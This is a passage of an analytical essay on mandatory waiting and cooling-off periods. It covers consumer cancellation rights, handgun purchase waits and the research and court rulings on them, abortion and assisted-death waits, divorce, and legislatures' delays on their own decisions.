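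Eidenmüller's argument for a right to cancel works better for shoes than for a roof sold at the doorstep. A buyer who has tried on shoes that pinch knows what is wrong and has a reason to act. The right helps a doorstep buyer only if her judgment recovers within the window and she then gets round to cancelling, and his argument covers only the first condition. Sovern worries that a right nobody uses can also take the place of better protection. When a customer sued the lender First Alliance over a loan, the company defended itself in the media by saying that the customer had had two opportunities to cancel.

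### Asking the buyer to confirm

Hoeppner's remedy is to reverse the default, so that the law would presume the buyer has withdrawn unless she confirms the contract. He compares this to the German rule that contracts signed by minors generally need a legal representative's consent. Here, the buyer's later self would act as the representative.

American reformers had a similar idea decades earlier. The National Consumer Law Center's model law of 1970 would have freed buyers from any contract made away from the seller's premises unless they confirmed it in writing. For Truth in Lending, the House of Representatives voted to make lenders disclose their terms at least three days before the borrower signed. Negotiators from the two chambers replaced this with a right to cancel afterwards and did not explain the change in their report.

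Requiring confirmation isn't always better for buyers than free returns, and the model by Michel and Stenzel can show when it is. Take the earlier treadmill again, worth $900 in a keen mood and $300 in an ordinary one, with projection bias still at one half. Suppose each buyer is keen half the time. She then predicts an average value of $750 when she is keen and $450 when she isn't, while the true average is $600. One firm sells treadmills and sets whatever price earns it the most. Ignoring the cost of the delay itself, the model gives these average results per potential buyer:

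| Cost to make a treadmill | No rule | Confirm after a wait | Free returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $320 | Loses $75 | Gains $150 | Breaks even |
| $400 | Loses $75 | Loses $37.50 | Breaks even |

With no rule, the firm charges $750 and sells only to people who are keen that day. A confirmation rule reduces those buyers from half the market to a quarter. If each unit costs the firm $320, it then earns more by lowering its price to $450 and selling to everyone. If each unit costs $400, a $450 price leaves too little profit, so the firm keeps charging $750 and the rule only reduces the number of people who overpay.

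When returns are free, the firm charges $900 in both cases, so buyers who still want the treadmill and keep it break even. Buyers therefore do better with confirmation at the lower cost and with free returns at the higher one.

The model assumes that everyone who wants to return a treadmill does so. If instead half of them never get round to it, and don't foresee this when they order, the firm still does best by charging $900. An eighth of all potential buyers then end up with a $900 treadmill that is worth $300 to them. The average loss across all potential buyers is $75, the same as with no rule.

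People also forget to confirm things they want. Let s be the share of buyers who would be better off without the contract, L the average loss if one of them keeps it, and G the average loss if one of the others misses out. If people are equally likely to do nothing under either rule, requiring confirmation does less harm when

s·L > (1 − s)·G

If an unwise roof contract costs a homeowner $2,000 and missing a good one costs her $500 (G), then requiring confirmation is better than a right to cancel when more than a fifth of buyers are making a mistake. G is small when a buyer who forgets to confirm can order again the following week, as she often can. But if her roof is leaking, G is large, and a right to cancel suits her better than a rule that delays the work.

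Waits also annoy people who have already decided. The Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974, known as RESPA, originally made American home buyers wait at least twelve days after receiving certain disclosures before they could complete a purchase. Some purchases took much longer, and some people suspected lenders of deliberately causing delays to discredit the law. Home buyers mobbed Senator William Proxmire at a Green Bay Packers football game and chanted "down with RESPA". Congress later amended the act, and by 2013 the rules required lenders to make the final disclosures available only one business day before completion.

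## Waiting before a gun purchase

About a dozen American states make people wait between buying a gun and receiving it, usually for three to ten days. A buyer who passes the background check still gets the gun after the wait. Legislators hope the delay will stop the few buyers who want a gun to do something they would not do a week later, such as kill themselves or a former partner.

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, list three ways a wait might prevent gun deaths. The buyer's anger or despair may fade before the gun arrives. The buyer may lose the opportunity, for example because the intended victim has left town. The wait may also deter someone with a bad but temporary motive from starting the purchase.

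### When a wait can save a life

A waiting period can prevent a shooting only if the impulse passes before the wait ends. Luca and colleagues cite a finding by Card and Dahl that domestic violence rises by 10 percent after the local football team unexpectedly loses, and anger of that kind probably fades within three days. A planned killing can happen long after the wait is over. The man who shot 18 people dead in Lewiston, Maine, on October 25, 2023 had bought the gun on July 6. Maine's legislature then passed a 72-hour wait, but as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Amendment Roundup* (2026) points out, the law would have made no difference to him. His wait would have ended more than three months before the attack.

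For a wait to work, the buyer must also have no other gun at hand. The Lewiston killer already had one, as did Ortega, a retired law enforcement officer who sued New Mexico over its seven-day wait. For them, a wait only delays the next gun. Once a buyer collects a gun and keeps it, the wait won't slow them down in a later crisis either.

Finally, for a wait to prevent suicides, there must be no quick substitute for the gun, or at least none as deadly. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, a research review, reports that about 90 percent of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, compared with 53 percent of attempts by hanging. If a wait led 100 people who would have shot themselves with a newly bought gun to attempt hanging instead, about 53 would die rather than 90. The number of lives saved could be smaller, because people who choose a gun may be more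 determined to die than people who choose hanging, and might remain so after switching methods.

Buyers can also avoid a wait by getting a gun somewhere else. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, which summarizes Arnold and Priestley's research on county death records from 1991 to 2019, reports that waiting periods had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one.

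A rough calculation shows how much these conditions limit the effect. Let n be the share of gun deaths that depend on a newly bought gun, and q the share of the impulses behind those deaths that end during the wait. Ignoring substitutes, the wait prevents a share n·q of all gun deaths. With a three-day wait and anger that lasts two days on average, the fading model gives a q of 78 percent. For gun homicides to fall by 17 percent, n would have to be about 22 percent, meaning that more than a fifth of gun killers had only just bought their gun. State death totals can't be used to calculate n. If it is much smaller, a 17 percent fall must come partly from something other than fading anger, such as people never starting a purchase.

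### Forty-five years of state laws

The 17 percent figure is the main result in Luca and colleagues. They recorded every change in state handgun waiting periods from 1970 to 2014 and matched them with yearly gun deaths. Forty-three states and the District of Columbia had a waiting period for at least some of that time.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose gun homicides fall by 20 percent in a state that adopts a wait and by 10 percent in states that change nothing. The remaining fall, from 90 to 80 on a scale where both started at 100, is about 11 percent, and the method credits it to the wait. Comparing levels would mislead because states with strict gun laws also tend to have fewer guns. The researchers' equation is

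ln(r) = α + λ + βW + γB + δX + ε

In this equation, r is the number of deaths per 100,000 adults in a given state and year. The state effect α accounts for fixed differences between states, and the year effect λ accounts for changes common to all states. W indicates a waiting period, B indicates a background check, and X holds controls such as poverty, alcohol consumption and age. The coefficient of interest, β, is the effect of the waiting period.

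The table gives the estimates, as percentages, from the versions with all the controls. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Deaths | Main model, 1977–2014 | Adding a trend for each state | Brady Act years, 1990–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun homicides | −17%* | −12%* | −17%* |
| Other homicides | −4% | −3% | −7% |
| Gun suicides | −7%* | −1% | −6%* |
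| Other suicides | −1% | +5% | +2% |

In the main model, gun homicides fall by about 36 a year in an average state. The margin of error is wide, with the reduction ranging from roughly 5 to 28 percent. Killings by other means did not rise, so people don't seem to have switched weapons. Luca and colleagues also tested start dates one or two years before each law took effect and found no significant fall before the wait began.

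The suicide result is weaker. Without the full set of controls, gun suicides fall by as much as 11 percent. But states that adopted waits may already have been on a different path. When the model allows each state its own straight-line trend, the fall in gun suicides nearly disappears and other suicides seem to rise, though the rise is just short of statistical significance. The researchers acknowledge this in the paper, but in a memo to Vermont legislators, *The Case for Handgun Waiting Period Legislation* (2020), Malhotra, Poliquin and Luca wrote, without the caveat, that waits reduce gun suicides by roughly 7 to 11 percent.

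Controlling for trends can also hide a real effect. If a law works a little better each year, a straight-line trend will include part of that improvement, which then isn't counted as an effect of the law. The suicide estimate therefore depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the laws, and the data can't fully test that assumption.

### The Brady Act

States may adopt waiting periods when killings are already rising or falling. For a cleaner comparison, Luca and colleagues studied the Brady Act, a federal law that took effect in February 1994. It required a background check on anyone who bought a handgun from a licensed dealer, and a five-day wait to give local police time to do the check. An instant national check replaced the wait in November 1998. Because Congress set both dates, they had little to do with crime in any one state.

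The act created new waiting periods in only 19 states, since the others already had a waiting period or their own instant check. In those 19 states, gun homicides fell by 17 percent relative to other states, the same drop as in the longer data, and gun suicides fell by 6 percent.

In an earlier study of the same law, Ludwig and Cook reported in 2000 that gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over in the states subject to the act, but they found no clear effect on homicide. Luca and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to 16 states that they classify differently. Ludwig and Cook counted 27 states as having gained a waiting period, but eight of them had not. Tennessee, for example, already made buyers wait fifteen days. If all 27 states were the same size, the eight unchanged states would make a true fall of 17 percent appear as about 12 percent. Luca and colleagues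 support each reclassification with a statute or an official document, so this correction looks sound.

The effect of the wait is harder to separate from that of the background check. All 19 states got both, so either could have caused a fall in killings. The model can distinguish the two effects only by using states that had one change without the other. Eight states gained a check but no new wait, and four others dropped the wait early because they had set up instant checks. When the researchers leave the background check out of the equation, the fall in gun homicides shrinks to about 10 percent and is no longer significant. This doesn't make the 17 percent estimate wrong, since the check belongs in the equation, but the estimate depends heavily on about a dozen states.

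### Why other studies disagree

Griffin Edwards and colleagues reached nearly the reverse conclusion in the *Economic Journal* in 2018. According to a news release from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, they studied changes in state waiting periods between 1990 and 2013 and found fewer gun suicides, no matching rise in other suicides and no effect on homicides.

The studies probably disagree partly because they cover different years. A study that begins in 1990 draws heavily on the Brady wait and its repeal, while one that begins in 1970 also uses two decades of earlier changes. Murder rates in American states changed a great deal over those decades for reasons unrelated to waits. Luca and colleagues concede that they can't control for everything that varied from state to state, and mention policing, drug use and exposure to lead. If drug killings fell faster in states with a wait,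 the method would overstate how much the wait reduced murders.

Luca and colleagues weight each state by population, and the effects get smaller when they weight all states equally. They take this to mean that waits work better in large states, but it could also mean that a few large states had other reasons to improve. However, leaving out any single state never turned the estimated effect into a rise.

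A newer statistical model gives little support to either result. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimates the effects of six kinds of gun law from the fifth year after they take effect. For waiting periods, it estimates that gun homicides are 1 percent lower, with a 95 percent range from 13 percent lower to 14 percent higher, and that gun suicides are 2 percent lower, with a range from 9 percent lower to 6 percent higher. It also estimates that total gun deaths are 5 percent lower, a larger drop than for either homicides or suicides, which together make up nearly all gun deaths, so the estimates are evidently imprecise.

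The 17 percent estimate is outside that range for homicides, but both studies are consistent with a fall of between 5 and 13 percent. That includes the 12 percent fall that Luca and colleagues found after adding state trends.

Later research on suicide mostly favors waits, though the estimates vary a lot. Compta and Hadah (2025) found a fall of 0.5 gun suicides per 100,000 people, which was not statistically significant. In a later version, Hadah and colleagues found a fall of 0.92 per 100,000, or 12 percent. They found no switch to other methods, and gun suicides rose where states repealed their waits. They also estimated that waits prevent about 3,000 deaths a year, which is roughly what 0.92 per 100,000 comes to for the entire American population, although most Americans live in states without a wait. A study by Goh and colleagues, which Psychiatric News reported in April 2026, links waiting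 periods, handgun permits and concealed-carry licences to lower rates of gun suicide.

### RAND's grade

The research organisation RAND has reviewed this literature for a decade. In 2020, its *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* reported "moderate" evidence, RAND's second-highest rating, that waiting periods reduce both gun suicides and total homicides. The reviewers count only studies that compare deaths before and after a law changes, not those that simply compare strict and lax states.

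In January, RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its gun policy research review, which draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first. RAND's announcement highlights stronger evidence for permit laws but doesn't mention waiting periods. According to We Are The Mighty, a military news site, the report associates waiting periods and other limits on access during a crisis with fewer suicides and, in some cases, fewer homicides. The Second Amendment Foundation, which calls the whole series anti-gun, also lists fewer homicides and suicides from waiting periods as one of the edition's major findings.

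The 2020 grade of "moderate" seems fair for suicide, where several research teams have found a decrease and the theory fits best. It seems too high for homicide, because the estimated effect varies so much with the years studied and the model used. A legislator could reasonably expect a small reduction in deaths, but should not promise 17 percent.

### The courts

Early state waiting periods, such as the one-day wait California adopted in 1923 and the seven-day wait New Jersey adopted in 1927, gave officials time to investigate the buyer. Over 90 percent of federal checks now take seconds or minutes, so that reason has largely gone, and the remaining waits have to be justified by their value as cooling-off periods. At least 14 states have dropped their waits since the instant check began, according to *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Murphy, Rowen and Wynosky, 2026), the challengers' request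 that the Supreme Court review Maine's waiting-period law.

Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required a two-step test for gun laws. A court first asks whether the words of the Second Amendment, which protects the right to "keep and bear Arms", cover what the law restricts. If they do, the government must show that the law fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns, and the court does not consider whether the law saves lives.

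Two federal appeals courts have applied this test to waiting periods and come out on opposite sides:

- In August 2025, the Tenth Circuit's *Ortega v. Lujan Grisham* held, by two votes to one, that New Mexico's seven-day wait was probably unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that nobody can keep a gun without first acquiring one. It found old laws that disarmed drunk people, but those applied to people who were actually drunk, whereas New Mexico's law treated every buyer as dangerous.
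- In April 2026, the First Circuit unanimously held that Maine's 72-hour wait was probably constitutional, as the Duke Center for Firearms Law (2026) reported. Judge Seth Aframe wrote that the amendment's words cover having and carrying guns, not buying them. On this view a law about purchases is suspect only if it is abusive.

The judges disagreed about whether a delay is a different kind of restriction from a ban. The First Circuit did not treat a short delay as a denial. The Tenth Circuit compared the wait to making newspapers hold a story for a week, which it thought the government plainly could not do. It acknowledged New Mexico's evidence that waiting periods save lives but held that the injury to constitutional rights outweighed that evidence. The dissenting judge put the number of lives saved at about 37 a year, a figure the New Mexico Governor's Office quoted in its response.

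Both rulings concerned temporary orders, not final judgments. The Tenth Circuit sent its case back to the trial court with instructions to block the law, but the New Mexico Department of Justice said in January 2026 guidance that the trial court still had to decide how broadly the order would apply. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the challenge to Maine's law, according to gun-rights commentator Cam Edwards's *Supreme Court Turns Away Challenge to Maine's Waiting Period Law* (2026). The two appeals courts therefore still disagree. Colorado, which has a three-day wait, is in the Tenth Circuit. Colorado Politics' *Federal judge hears arguments about Colorado's 3-day gun purchase waiting period* (2026) describes a trial judge considering in August whether *Ortega* conflicts with an earlier ruling that upheld a minimum age for buying guns.

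The Maine case also raised the concern that a wait can endanger the buyer. Murphy and colleagues describe a young woman with a stalker whose local police, an hour's drive away, advised her to buy a gun. Maine's law made her wait three days. The Maine Coalition to End Domestic Violence told the court that a gun bought for protection was more likely to be used against the victim, and that the coalition could help keep victims safe during the wait. Death statistics partly address the concern, because a woman killed while waiting for her gun would count as a homicide, and the studies that find any effect on homicide find a net fall. But the statistics leave out assaults and fear, and an average is weak evidence about her case.

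### Changed minds or lost occasions

None of this shows what the people who didn't kill were thinking. State totals would be the same whether a would-be buyer calmed down, found that the intended victim had moved away, or never went to the shop because of the wait. To find out, a researcher would need dealers' records of guns that buyers paid for and never collected, and then interviews with those buyers or their later police and death records.

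The timing of the effect gives a small clue to how waiting periods work. If they worked mainly by keeping some people from ever owning a gun, the effect should grow as more purchases are prevented. In Luca and colleagues' data, gun homicides were about 17 percent lower one year after a waiting period took effect and still about 17 percent lower from the fourth year on. The yearly estimates are imprecise, but they fit a delay of urgent purchases better than a slow decline in ownership. They don't distinguish between buyers changing their minds and the occasion for violence passing before they could get a gun.

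The right length for a waiting period depends on how it works. If it gives anger time to fade, it should outlast the anger. If it works because the occasion passes, it should outlast the typical occasion, which may be a single evening. If a second trip to the shop puts people off, one day might do nearly as well as ten. Luca and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right because their main equation records only whether a state has a wait. It counts a two-day wait, a fifteen-day wait and a permit system that merely slows the purchase the same.

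## Waiting before abortion, assisted death and divorce

Gun laws raise the question of whether a dangerous impulse fades before the wait ends. Rule-makers also have to consider how the wait harms people who have already made up their minds. A hunter who buys a rifle in spring for the autumn season loses almost nothing by waiting three days, but a pregnant woman, a dying patient or a wife leaving a violent husband may lose a great deal by having to wait.

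Counting how many people drop out during a wait doesn't show whether it works, because some may have changed their minds while others may still have wanted to go ahead but couldn't manage the wait.

### Reconsidering or giving up

American abortion laws offer a way to tell these two groups apart. After the Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992, many states adopted waits of their own. By 2018, fifteen states had a one-trip wait, which lets a woman receive the required information remotely and visit the clinic once. Eleven had a two-trip wait, which requires her to hear the information in person and return for the abortion. Both kinds give her time to reflect, usually at least a day.

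Let r be the share of women who reconsider during the wait, and b the share who still want an abortion but can't get one because of the wait. The total fall in abortions is then

fall = r + b

Living far from a clinic doesn't give anyone more time to think, so r should be about the same everywhere. But b should be larger where the journey is longer and where women have less money.

Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, used the same difference-in-differences method as the gun studies, comparing changes from 1992 to 2018 in states that adopted waits with changes in other states.

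| Estimated effect | One-trip wait | Two-trip wait |
|---|---|---|
| Abortions among state residents | No lasting fall | −8.9% |
| Share of abortions in the second trimester | +3.2% | +19.1% |
| Births | +0.5% | +1.5% |

Births rose by about as much as one would expect if most of the missing abortions had become births. In an average year there were 13.7 abortions and 64.5 births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. If every missing abortion had led to a birth, births would have risen by about 1.9 percent, so the estimated rise of 1.5 percent accounts for roughly three quarters of the missing abortions. More careful contraception, miscarriages and self-induced abortions could explain the rest.

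Myers then used county-level data on births to women aged 15 to 29 to test whether the effect of a two-trip waiting period depended on distance.

| Distance to the nearest abortion provider | Rise in births under a two-trip wait |
|---|---|
| Nearest quarter of counties | 2.3% |
| Second quarter | 2.8% |
| Third quarter | 4.9% |
| Farthest quarter | 7.8% |

Poverty made a similar difference. Births rose by 1.6 percent in the least poor counties and by 4.5 percent in the poorest. Myers points out that people generally have more children in good economic times, so if the wait worked by making women reconsider, births should have risen most, not least, in prosperous counties.

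These figures put a rough upper limit on reconsideration. If r is the same everywhere, it can't be larger than the total effect in the counties nearest a clinic. Reconsideration would then explain at most 2.3 of the 7.8 percent in the farthest counties, or about 30 percent. The same calculation for the poorest counties gives about 36 percent. The true shares are probably lower, because even a woman who lives near a clinic may have to miss work twice and arrange childcare.

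The test has weaknesses. Women in remote counties may think differently about abortion and so may be more likely to reconsider. Doctors may also be more persuasive in person than by telephone, in which case two-trip laws would change more minds as well as adding to the burden. Among women aged 30 to 44, the effect grew with distance but showed no consistent pattern by income. Still, the pattern among younger women is hard to explain unless the burden has a large effect.

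Surveys also suggest that few women change their minds. Myers cites studies in which about 90 percent of women were confident of their decision when they first contacted a provider. In a study of 500 women at Utah clinics, fewer than 5 percent said the information visit and the wait had made them less certain, and most of those had felt conflicted when they arrived. A woman who becomes less certain may still go ahead with the abortion.

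### How two days became weeks in Tennessee

From 2015, Tennessee required a doctor to give a woman certain information in person at least 48 hours before an abortion. Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2019), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, compared the state's residents with those of 26 other states, then with those of 12 states that had better records of where patients lived.

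Before the waiting-period law, between 6 and 7 percent of Tennessee women who had abortions had them in the second trimester. By 2016 the share was about 11 percent, while it had fallen slightly in the other states. Lindo and Pineda-Torres estimate that the law raised the share by 3.2 to 4.9 percentage points, an increase of 48 to 73 percent over its 2014 level.

Because only one state changed its law, they checked whether chance could explain the result. They repeated the calculation for each of the other states as if it had passed the law, and none showed as large a rise. They also compared Tennessee with a "synthetic Tennessee", a weighted average of other states that matched its record before 2015, and again found a large rise. Their estimates suggest that the total number of abortions fell by more than a tenth, but they couldn't rule out chance.

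Most of the rise in the second-trimester share of Tennessee's abortions, from 6.7 to 9.9 percent, must come from women who had their abortions later than they otherwise would have. If the rise came only from women deciding against abortion in the first trimester, about a third of all the women would have had to do so. The number of abortions at the state's clinics fell by only 9 percent, from 12,373 in the year before the law to 11,235 in the year after, according to the Sixth Circuit's appeal ruling on it, *Bristol Reg'l Women's Center et al. v. Slatery et al* (2021).

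The delays were much longer than 48 hours because the clinics had to see every patient twice. At the trial, a Planned Parenthood doctor said that the wait for a first appointment had grown from under a week to between one and three weeks, and that the second appointment could take up to four weeks more. Medication abortion was available in Tennessee only until the tenth week of pregnancy. The director of a Memphis clinic testified that over thirteen months, 41 patients had missed that deadline because of the law and 14 had missed the clinic's own deadline for surgical abortion for the same reason.

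Lindo and Pineda-Torres added up what the law could cost a woman who lived far from a clinic and had to pay for childcare.

| Extra cost | Up to |
|---|---|
| Clinic fees for the counselling visit | $70 |
| Petrol for that visit | $66 |
| Childcare during that visit | $120 |
| Higher fee for the abortion after a five-week delay | $575 |
| Petrol to reach a clinic that still offers it | $38 |
| Childcare during the longer journey | $60 |
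| Total | $929 |

The total is a worst case that assumes a six-hour round trip for the counselling and a five-week delay. A woman who lived near a clinic and got her second appointment promptly might pay only $25 to $70 more. Lindo and Pineda-Torres couldn't tell how long the typical delay was. But many patients were poor, and $929 was more than half the monthly income of a family of three at the federal poverty line in 2014, which was $1,649. Lindo had been an expert witness in litigation over this law, though he and Pineda-Torres did the study after that work had ended.

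### The case for reflection and the case against

Tennessee's legislators said they wanted to give women full information and enough time to consider it, and to reduce coerced abortions. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2020), the legislators had no data suggesting that women seeking abortions lacked the information they needed. One senator defended a 48-hour wait as sensible, and said a 24-hour wait would probably end too late in the day for an abortion and push it into the next day anyway.

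The state's main witness on decision-making was Priscilla Coleman, a psychology professor. She testified that women facing an abortion are under acute stress, that people under stress decide more hurriedly and emotionally, and that time lets them recover. This hot-state argument is plausible for some patients. But on cross-examination, she agreed that it would take an "inferential leap" to apply the studies she relied on to a 48-hour wait.

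The clinics replied that they already looked for doubt. Staff discussed the alternatives with each patient and asked whether anyone was pressuring her. At the Memphis clinic, a patient who showed any reservation did not have an abortion that day, and another practice made unsure patients wait at least 24 hours. Selective waits avoid delaying women who are certain, but staff have to notice the doubt, and a woman whose partner is forcing her may hide it. A universal wait also applies to her, although two more days living with him may not help.

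In October 2020 the trial judge, Bernard Friedman, struck down the waiting period, finding that it imposed serious costs and delays without improving women's decisions. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Federal Court Strikes Down Tennessee's Forced Waiting Period for Abortions*, a press release from an organisation that represented the clinics, quotes him calling it "highly insulting and paternalistic" to suggest that women must cool off before a procedure they have already decided to have. He added that men faced no such waits. Catholic News Agency reported that he also cited a study in which about 95 percent of women did not regret their abortion five years later. The study suggests that few women could have benefited from the wait, and it doesn't show that two more days would have changed the decisions of the rest.

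The Sixth Circuit reversed his ruling in August 2021 by nine to seven. Under *Casey*, a state could regulate abortion if it had a rational reason and did not put a "substantial obstacle" in the way of a large fraction of the women affected. The majority held that the state could rely on "rational speculation" without evidence, and that a 9 percent fall in abortions did not amount to a large fraction. It also noted that the decline had followed the national trend.

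The number of abortions is a poor measure of delay, since a woman who has an abortion at fourteen weeks instead of eight is still counted once. The dissenting judges argued that the majority had disregarded evidence of the law's effects on these women, including surgery they could otherwise have avoided and having to spend money they needed for food and rent.

Judge John Bush agreed with the majority and added that the clinics had to distinguish women whom the law had stopped from women who had freely decided to continue the pregnancy. Even a 100 percent fall in abortions would not have been enough on its own, he wrote, because the law might have persuaded everyone. He is right that a total can't separate r from b. He suggested a statistical analysis. Myers's comparison of counties, published two months before the ruling, is the kind he had in mind, though it covers many states and relies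 on births rather than on women's reasons. The clinics didn't record why patients failed to return, and a Planned Parenthood executive testified that it was impossible to know.

A legislature that wants to know whether its waiting period changes minds could fund a follow-up survey of people who don't come back, with safeguards for their privacy. It can also hold itself to a higher standard of proof than courts use when they defer to legislatures. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, so federal courts no longer apply the test that decided both Tennessee rulings.

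### Assisted death

The case for a mandatory wait looks unusually strong where the law allows doctors to help terminally ill patients die. Death is irreversible, and the wish to die may come from pain that better treatment would relieve, from depression, or from the fear of being a burden to relatives. A wait also gives a doctor or family member time to notice if someone is pressuring the patient.

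Some patients may die or become unable to decide during the wait, and the formula for fading anger also gives a rough estimate of how many. If patients with a given condition remain able to decide for 180 days on average, about 8 percent lose the chance to choose during a 15-day wait. The figure is 39 percent if the average is 30 days and 78 percent if it is 10 days. These averages are illustrative, but they show that a rule that only briefly delays some patients can be nearly a ban for others.

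A lawmaker might therefore waive the wait for patients whom doctors expect to die before it ends. Such a patient would lose days of life rather than years if her decision were mistaken, and the wait could leave her suffering until she dies.

One argument for keeping the wait is that doctors can misjudge how long someone will live, so a patient wrongly expected to die within a fortnight loses the protection when she has months left. Fear and confusion may also be worst near the end, when a doctor has the least time to tell a settled wish from a passing one. Someone who thinks a person's last days have great value will also reject the claim that a mistake near death does little harm.

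The waiver can be safer if it removes only the wait and keeps the checks. A second doctor could see the patient alone within a day and ask about pain, mood and pressure from others. This would not catch despair that lifts on its own after a week, which only a wait can reveal, but a patient with three days to live would die before a fifteen-day wait could reveal it.

### Divorce

Couples who choose covenant marriage, available in three American states, agree in advance to a longer divorce process. An ordinary waiting period for divorce applies to everyone, including couples who separated years ago and have nothing left to discuss.

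Suppose 120,000 couples a year divorce by registering at a government office, 10,000 each month, and the government introduces a one-month wait on 1 January. Nobody can complete a divorce that month, so the offices register 110,000 in the first year. Divorces appear to fall by 8 percent, although no couple has reconciled. If 5,000 couples also bring their divorces forward to December to avoid the rule, registrations go from 125,000 to 105,000, an apparent fall of 16 percent. In the second year of the rule, registrations return to 120,000.

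Couples may also have another way to divorce. Suppose the wait applies only to registered divorces, 30,000 couples a year already divorce in court, and the figures settle as follows.

| Divorces per year | Before the wait | After the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Through a court | 30,000 | 45,000 |
| Total | 150,000 | 145,000 |

At most 5,000 couples have stayed married, though a government that looked only at registrations would report 20,000 saved marriages. The other 15,000 have gone through a slower and probably more expensive procedure. Some of the 5,000 may be living apart and still married only because they can't afford a lawyer. As with abortion, researchers can check whether the fall is larger among poorer couples and those far from a court. They can also follow the couples who withdrew their applications and count how many are still living together two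 years later.

A divorce also involves two people, and one may change their mind when the other doesn't. If either spouse can cancel an agreed divorce during the wait, the one who wants to leave needs the other's consent until the end. The wait gives a couple who quarrelled a chance to make up, but it also gives a violent husband who agreed in a calm moment a month to withdraw, and his wife may be living with him throughout.

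### When the wait ends at a worse moment

A person's circumstances, as well as her mood, can change while she waits. In Tennessee, the fee for an abortion rose in steps with the length of the pregnancy, so a single day's delay could add up to $175 if it took a woman past a step, and nothing otherwise. An average cost per day would hide this difference. Whoever sets a waiting period needs to know which deadlines fall shortly after the decision and how many people are close to them.

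People who know about a wait may also act differently before it starts. Lindo and Pineda-Torres mention that women might make arrangements sooner because they expect obstacles, which would offset some of the delay. But a woman who books the counselling visit before she has decided, to be sure of a place, has taken the first step earlier than she would have without the rule. A patient with a terminal illness might likewise request an assisted death while still undecided, so that the wait is over if he chooses to go ahead. That does no harm if he feels free to leave the permission unused, but the date of his request is then weak evidence of how long he has wanted to die.

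Suppose a woman who wants a medication abortion is nine and a half weeks pregnant at her counselling visit. She could still have one after the 48-hour wait, but the clinic's next free appointment is a week away. By then she will be past the ten-week limit and will have to choose between having the child and having a surgical abortion, perhaps in another city.

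## Delays that legislatures put on their own decisions

Legislatures that impose waiting periods on patients and gun buyers also delay their own decisions. These delays are the closest precedent for a company board that wants to slow its own decisions, because the people who must wait also write the rule and can often suspend it.

In a December 1787 letter to James Madison, Jefferson called the instability of American laws "an immense evil". He proposed that constitutions require a year between writing out a bill's final text and passing it. Nobody could change the text during that year, and passing the bill sooner would take two thirds of both houses. The law professor Blackman (2013) made a similar proposal in *I agree with Jefferson on Waiting Period for Laws*, arguing that if gun buyers need a cooling-off period, legislatures do too. His version would let a legislature act at once in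 an emergency, but the law would lapse after a set number of days unless a supermajority kept renewing it.

The rules that legislatures have adopted differ most in who can skip the wait.

| Rule | Length of the wait | Who can skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional amendments in Sweden | Until after a general election | Nobody |
| Britain's Parliament Acts | About a year | The House of Lords, by passing the bill |
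| Readings in the US Senate | Three legislative days, if any senator insists | The Senate, by unanimous consent |
| Publication of bills in California | 72 hours | Two thirds of a house, if the governor has declared an emergency |
| Readings in the British House of Commons | Usually days or weeks | A simple majority |
| Publication of bills in the US House | 72 hours | A simple majority |

A reading is a stage at which a chamber considers a bill, and spreading the readings over several days delays the decision. A legislative day lasts until the chamber adjourns, so it can be much shorter or longer than a calendar day.

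### Passion, information and changing majorities

Madison told the Federal Convention of 1787 that the people needed protection against the "transient impressions" into which they might be led. In *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, Elster divides the motives in such assemblies into reason, interest and passion. He notes that some constitution-makers mainly want to stop future politicians from pursuing their own interests, while others want to restrain those politicians' passions. Given his view that emotions tend to fade quickly, a delay suits the second aim much better, since a party that would gain seats from a new electoral system will still want it a year later.

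Rules meant to cool future passions are usually written by people in the middle of a crisis. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), Elster finds that new constitutions almost always follow an upheaval such as a revolution, a defeat in war or an economic collapse. Sweden's 1974 constitution is one of his few exceptions. Two parliamentary commissions worked on it, and the process took almost two decades.

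Elster also argues that constitution-makers should make amendment fairly easy, since a constitution should not favour the values of the generation that wrote it. A delay fits this advice better than a supermajority requirement does. If an amendment needs two thirds of the votes, a minority of just over a third can block it forever, whereas a simple majority that has to vote twice can pass it if the majority lasts until the second vote.

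A supermajority rule can get in the way of self-binding. Two thirds of each house of Congress must normally propose an amendment to the American constitution, and three quarters of the states must approve it. By 1993 only 27 of more than 10,000 proposed amendments had succeeded, according to Boudreaux and Pritchard's *Rewriting the Constitution* (1993). They argue that these requirements prevent the majority from adopting new restraints on itself.

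Delays also serve purposes other than restraining passion. Gersen and Posner point out that the timing of a law determines when its costs and benefits arrive, and therefore which officials, citizens and private groups gain from it. They want timing rules to reduce agency problems, which exist within the legislature as well as between it and the public. Party leaders may know what is in a 1,000-page bill when most of their members don't, and a delay of a few days gives the members time to read it.

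Power can change hands during a longer delay. Herz-Roiphe and Grewal (2015), in *Make Me Democratic, But Not Yet*, discuss "sunrise" amendments, which take effect only after a long delay. Legislators who can't tell whether a rule will help or hurt their own side have less reason to rig it. But when a law affects only a later generation, the people it affects can't vote out the legislators who passed it.

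### Voting twice, with an election in between

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, must make two identical decisions, with a general election in between, to amend the constitution. The newly elected members can only adopt or reject the text. In a Riksdag committee document, the Social Democrats explain that the gap lets people discuss the proposal before they vote. The proposal must also reach the chamber at least nine months before the election. The election is always required, but five sixths of the constitutional committee can waive the nine-month rule.

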